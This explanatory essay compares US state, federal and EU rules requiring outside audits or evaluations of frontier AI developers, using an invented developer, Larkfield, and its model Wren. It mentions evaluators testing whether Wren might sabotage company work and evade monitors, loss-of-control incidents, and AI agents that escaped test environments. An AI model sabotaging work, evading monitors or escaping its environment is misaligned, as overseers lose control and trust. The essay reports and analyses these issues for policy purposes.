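Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the third state to regulate the largest AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require them to hire an auditor. The law closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

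Developers in this group must publish a safety framework, follow it and update it every year. They must also publish a report before deploying a new or substantially changed model. Some information goes only to the state. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers must regularly send the Illinois emergency management agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

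From 1 January 2028 the developer must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The law regulates the auditor's access and how the developer reports, keeps and publishes the results, according to the official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes civil penalties with a separate maximum for repeat violations.

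The framework must cover risks from internal use, so an Illinois auditor will have reason to look beyond the public product. This matters because an unreleased model can also do harm, as in the July attack on Hugging Face.

The audit's weakness is that the law mainly requires a developer to follow a framework it wrote itself. An auditor can check whether Larkfield, the invented developer, kept a promise to run monitors on everything its model Wren does, but she has very little to test if Larkfield promises only "monitoring appropriate to the risk". A developer that expects an audit may have a reason to write vaguer promises, so Illinois officials would need to watch for frameworks that lose detail before 2028.

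### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose their use of outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Inventing an outside review would break the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

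New York's amended RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. It requires developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. It does not require an independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the audit requirement as the notable difference between Illinois's law and those of the other two states.

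California has since begun to regulate the assessors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme under the state's Government Operations Agency. Its main feature is Independent Verification Organizations that will assess AI systems and models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney. The office says these organizations must have suitable expertise and that the agency must certify them by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

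An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards for AI auditors to apply, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The minimum set covered compliance with California law, and the advanced set was for systems that went substantially beyond it. The final law leaves the work with an existing agency.

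California will therefore have approved assessors but will not require developers to hire one. Illinois will require it, starting on the same day as California's deadline for certifying its first assessors. An Illinois developer could sensibly choose a California-certified organisation, though the two states do not seem to have arranged this.

### Could Congress override the states?

No federal law had displaced these state rules by early December 2026, but a bill in Congress might. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. It would require independent audits, incident reporting and risk frameworks, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

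Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Illinois passed its audit requirement before the bill appeared, but the requirement only takes effect in 2028, so lawyers could argue over whether it is "new". On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version under which the federal rules would be a minimum and stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full revised text was not yet public at the end of November.

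If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for rules on frontier models, with support from some Republicans. Trump could veto any bill they pass.

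His administration has opposed state laws too. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate calling a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, "unfixable", and that the bill later died in the Senate. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so Illinois's audit duty stands unless a court or Congress removes it.

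### The European Union

The EU's AI Act calls the most powerful models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. It sets no minimum revenue. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave. The provider must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act lets the provider do the testing itself. Under Article 92, the European Commission can also evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

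The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can show that it meets these duties. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission by other means that it complies.

With two exceptions, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. An evaluator is qualified if it has expertise in the risk and experience in testing models, can keep information secure, and agrees to protect commercial secrets. The company must give the evaluator enough access, information and time.

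The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, generally one that has already had a full risk assessment. The company has to show that the new model does at most negligibly better on relevant benchmarks and has no known difference that would materially raise the risk. This spares a company from repeating the work for a smaller, cheaper version. It should not apply to a model that is clearly more capable than anything before it.

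The second applies when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators are scarce, so a company could search in good faith and still not find one, but it could also fail because it offered a low fee and a tight schedule.

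In either case the company must justify the omission in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If evaluators took part, the report includes anything they wrote, as far as confidentiality allows. The public may see only a summary. After release, signatories also give independent evaluators free access for further testing and promise not to take legal action over good-faith tests. The exception for similar models also applies to this access.

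The Code calls for evaluation of a model but does not require an outsider to check whether the company follows its own procedures. An EU evaluator might find that Wren can help design a pathogen without ever learning that a manager had skipped the approval step. An Illinois auditor would look for the skipped step but might not test Wren's abilities in biology.

### Larkfield under each rule

Suppose Larkfield is large enough to meet every threshold, sells Wren in Europe, and has signed both the Accord and the Code. Its advisory panel, made up of a former defence secretary, a Nobel prize-winning biologist and a retired judge, meets four times a year for briefings. Larkfield also has six embedded evaluators, who spend four months studying whether Wren might sabotage the company's work and whether the monitors would detect it. The evaluators do not test Wren's knowledge of biology or examine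 how managers approve releases.

| Rule | Does the panel satisfy it? | Do the embedded evaluators? | What Larkfield still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | In part, because they assess the monitors | Have outsiders assess the other controls, and appoint a board committee |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No, because they do not audit compliance | Hire a yearly auditor from 2028 |
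| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Neither law requires outsiders | Neither law requires outsiders | Describe its use of outsiders truthfully |
| California SB 813 | No | Only if the state certifies them for this work and Larkfield takes part | Nothing, since the scheme is voluntary |
| EU AI Act alone | No | They help, but Larkfield could use its own staff | Evaluate the other systemic risks |
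| EU Code of Practice | No | Yes for loss of control, if they are qualified | Find evaluators for biological, cyber and manipulation risks, unless an exception applies |

The panel does not satisfy any of the rules that require outside assessment, because its members have not assessed anything. If Larkfield gave the biologist a version of Wren without safeguards, a secure computer and two months, she could meet the Code's requirements for assessing biological risk, provided she had experience in testing models and was independent of the company. She would then be working as an evaluator rather than an adviser. Her fee for sitting on the panel might be a reason to doubt her independence.

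The embedded evaluators do better, but their report would not meet every requirement. To satisfy the Illinois law, Larkfield could extend their contract to include checking its compliance. The evaluators would need staff who could review approval records and interview managers, and someone would have to consider whether a team that had spent months advising Larkfield on its monitors could fairly audit those monitors.

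### Should audits be compulsory?

Supporters of mandatory outside assessment argue that under disclosure rules, the public has to rely on the developer's own account. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. METR's finding that Anthropic's August risk report understated the company's acceleration supports their argument. METR needed Anthropic's permission to see the internal data, and a developer with more to hide could have refused. Voluntary programmes are also likely to attract the companies that least need outside assessment.

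McNerney also gives a political reason, which is that Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks itself. Trahan made a similar complaint, telling CNN that the Super Intelligence Force was no substitute for legislation, according to UA.News. States have other tools, such as lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November over incidents involving a loss of control, but a lawsuit usually comes after something has gone wrong.

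Critics fear that companies will treat a compulsory audit as a form to fill in. The missing audits under New York City's law on hiring software show that this fear is reasonable. Illinois's law should be harder to avoid, because revenue and training computation are fairly definite quantities and only a handful of developers exceed both thresholds. But its audits could still be superficial, because there is no agreed standard for an adequate safeguard. Critics can fairly argue that a clean report on a weak framework might reassure people more than it should.

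Supporters can answer that auditing rarely begins with finished standards, and that developers and auditors will have had eighteen months between the law's signing and the first audits. I think the two sides are partly arguing about different things. An auditor can check whether the monitors were switched on without knowing how to measure alignment, and a legislature could require that check now and leave harder judgements until the tests improve.

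Cost is a weaker objection to these laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, argued at a panel in December that inconsistent state rules fall most heavily on smaller businesses and could make some services leave a state altogether. His examples included conflicting rules on age verification, which affect many small firms, whereas frontier audits do not. Even a $1 million audit would cost only 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. Schruers's case for one national standard is stronger if several states demand different audits of the same company, because the burden could then be heavier.

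Others at the panel wanted national rules that kept the states' protections. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought Congress should find the strongest state laws and match them. Fiefia, the Utah legislator, said of a proposed three-year freeze on state laws that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and Illinois's audits are meant to address those risks.

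The fear of government control is harder to dismiss. A state that certifies auditors can refuse to certify one it dislikes, and a government that receives their reports can use them against a company for unrelated reasons. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed how far an administration may go when a developer refuses its terms. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson helps lead the Super Intelligence Force while his agency investigates OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments, as Stan reported. Even if the investigation is justified, an evaluator that could face legal demands from the government might become more careful about what it writes down, and companies might become more careful about what they show it.

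Illinois avoids some of this by letting the developer choose its auditor, but that brings back the commercial pressure on auditors to be lenient. California puts more trust in a state agency. A legislature could divide the power, though nobody has tried this with frontier AI. For instance, an independent body could assign auditors from a certified list, and both developers and auditors could have a right to appeal to a court.
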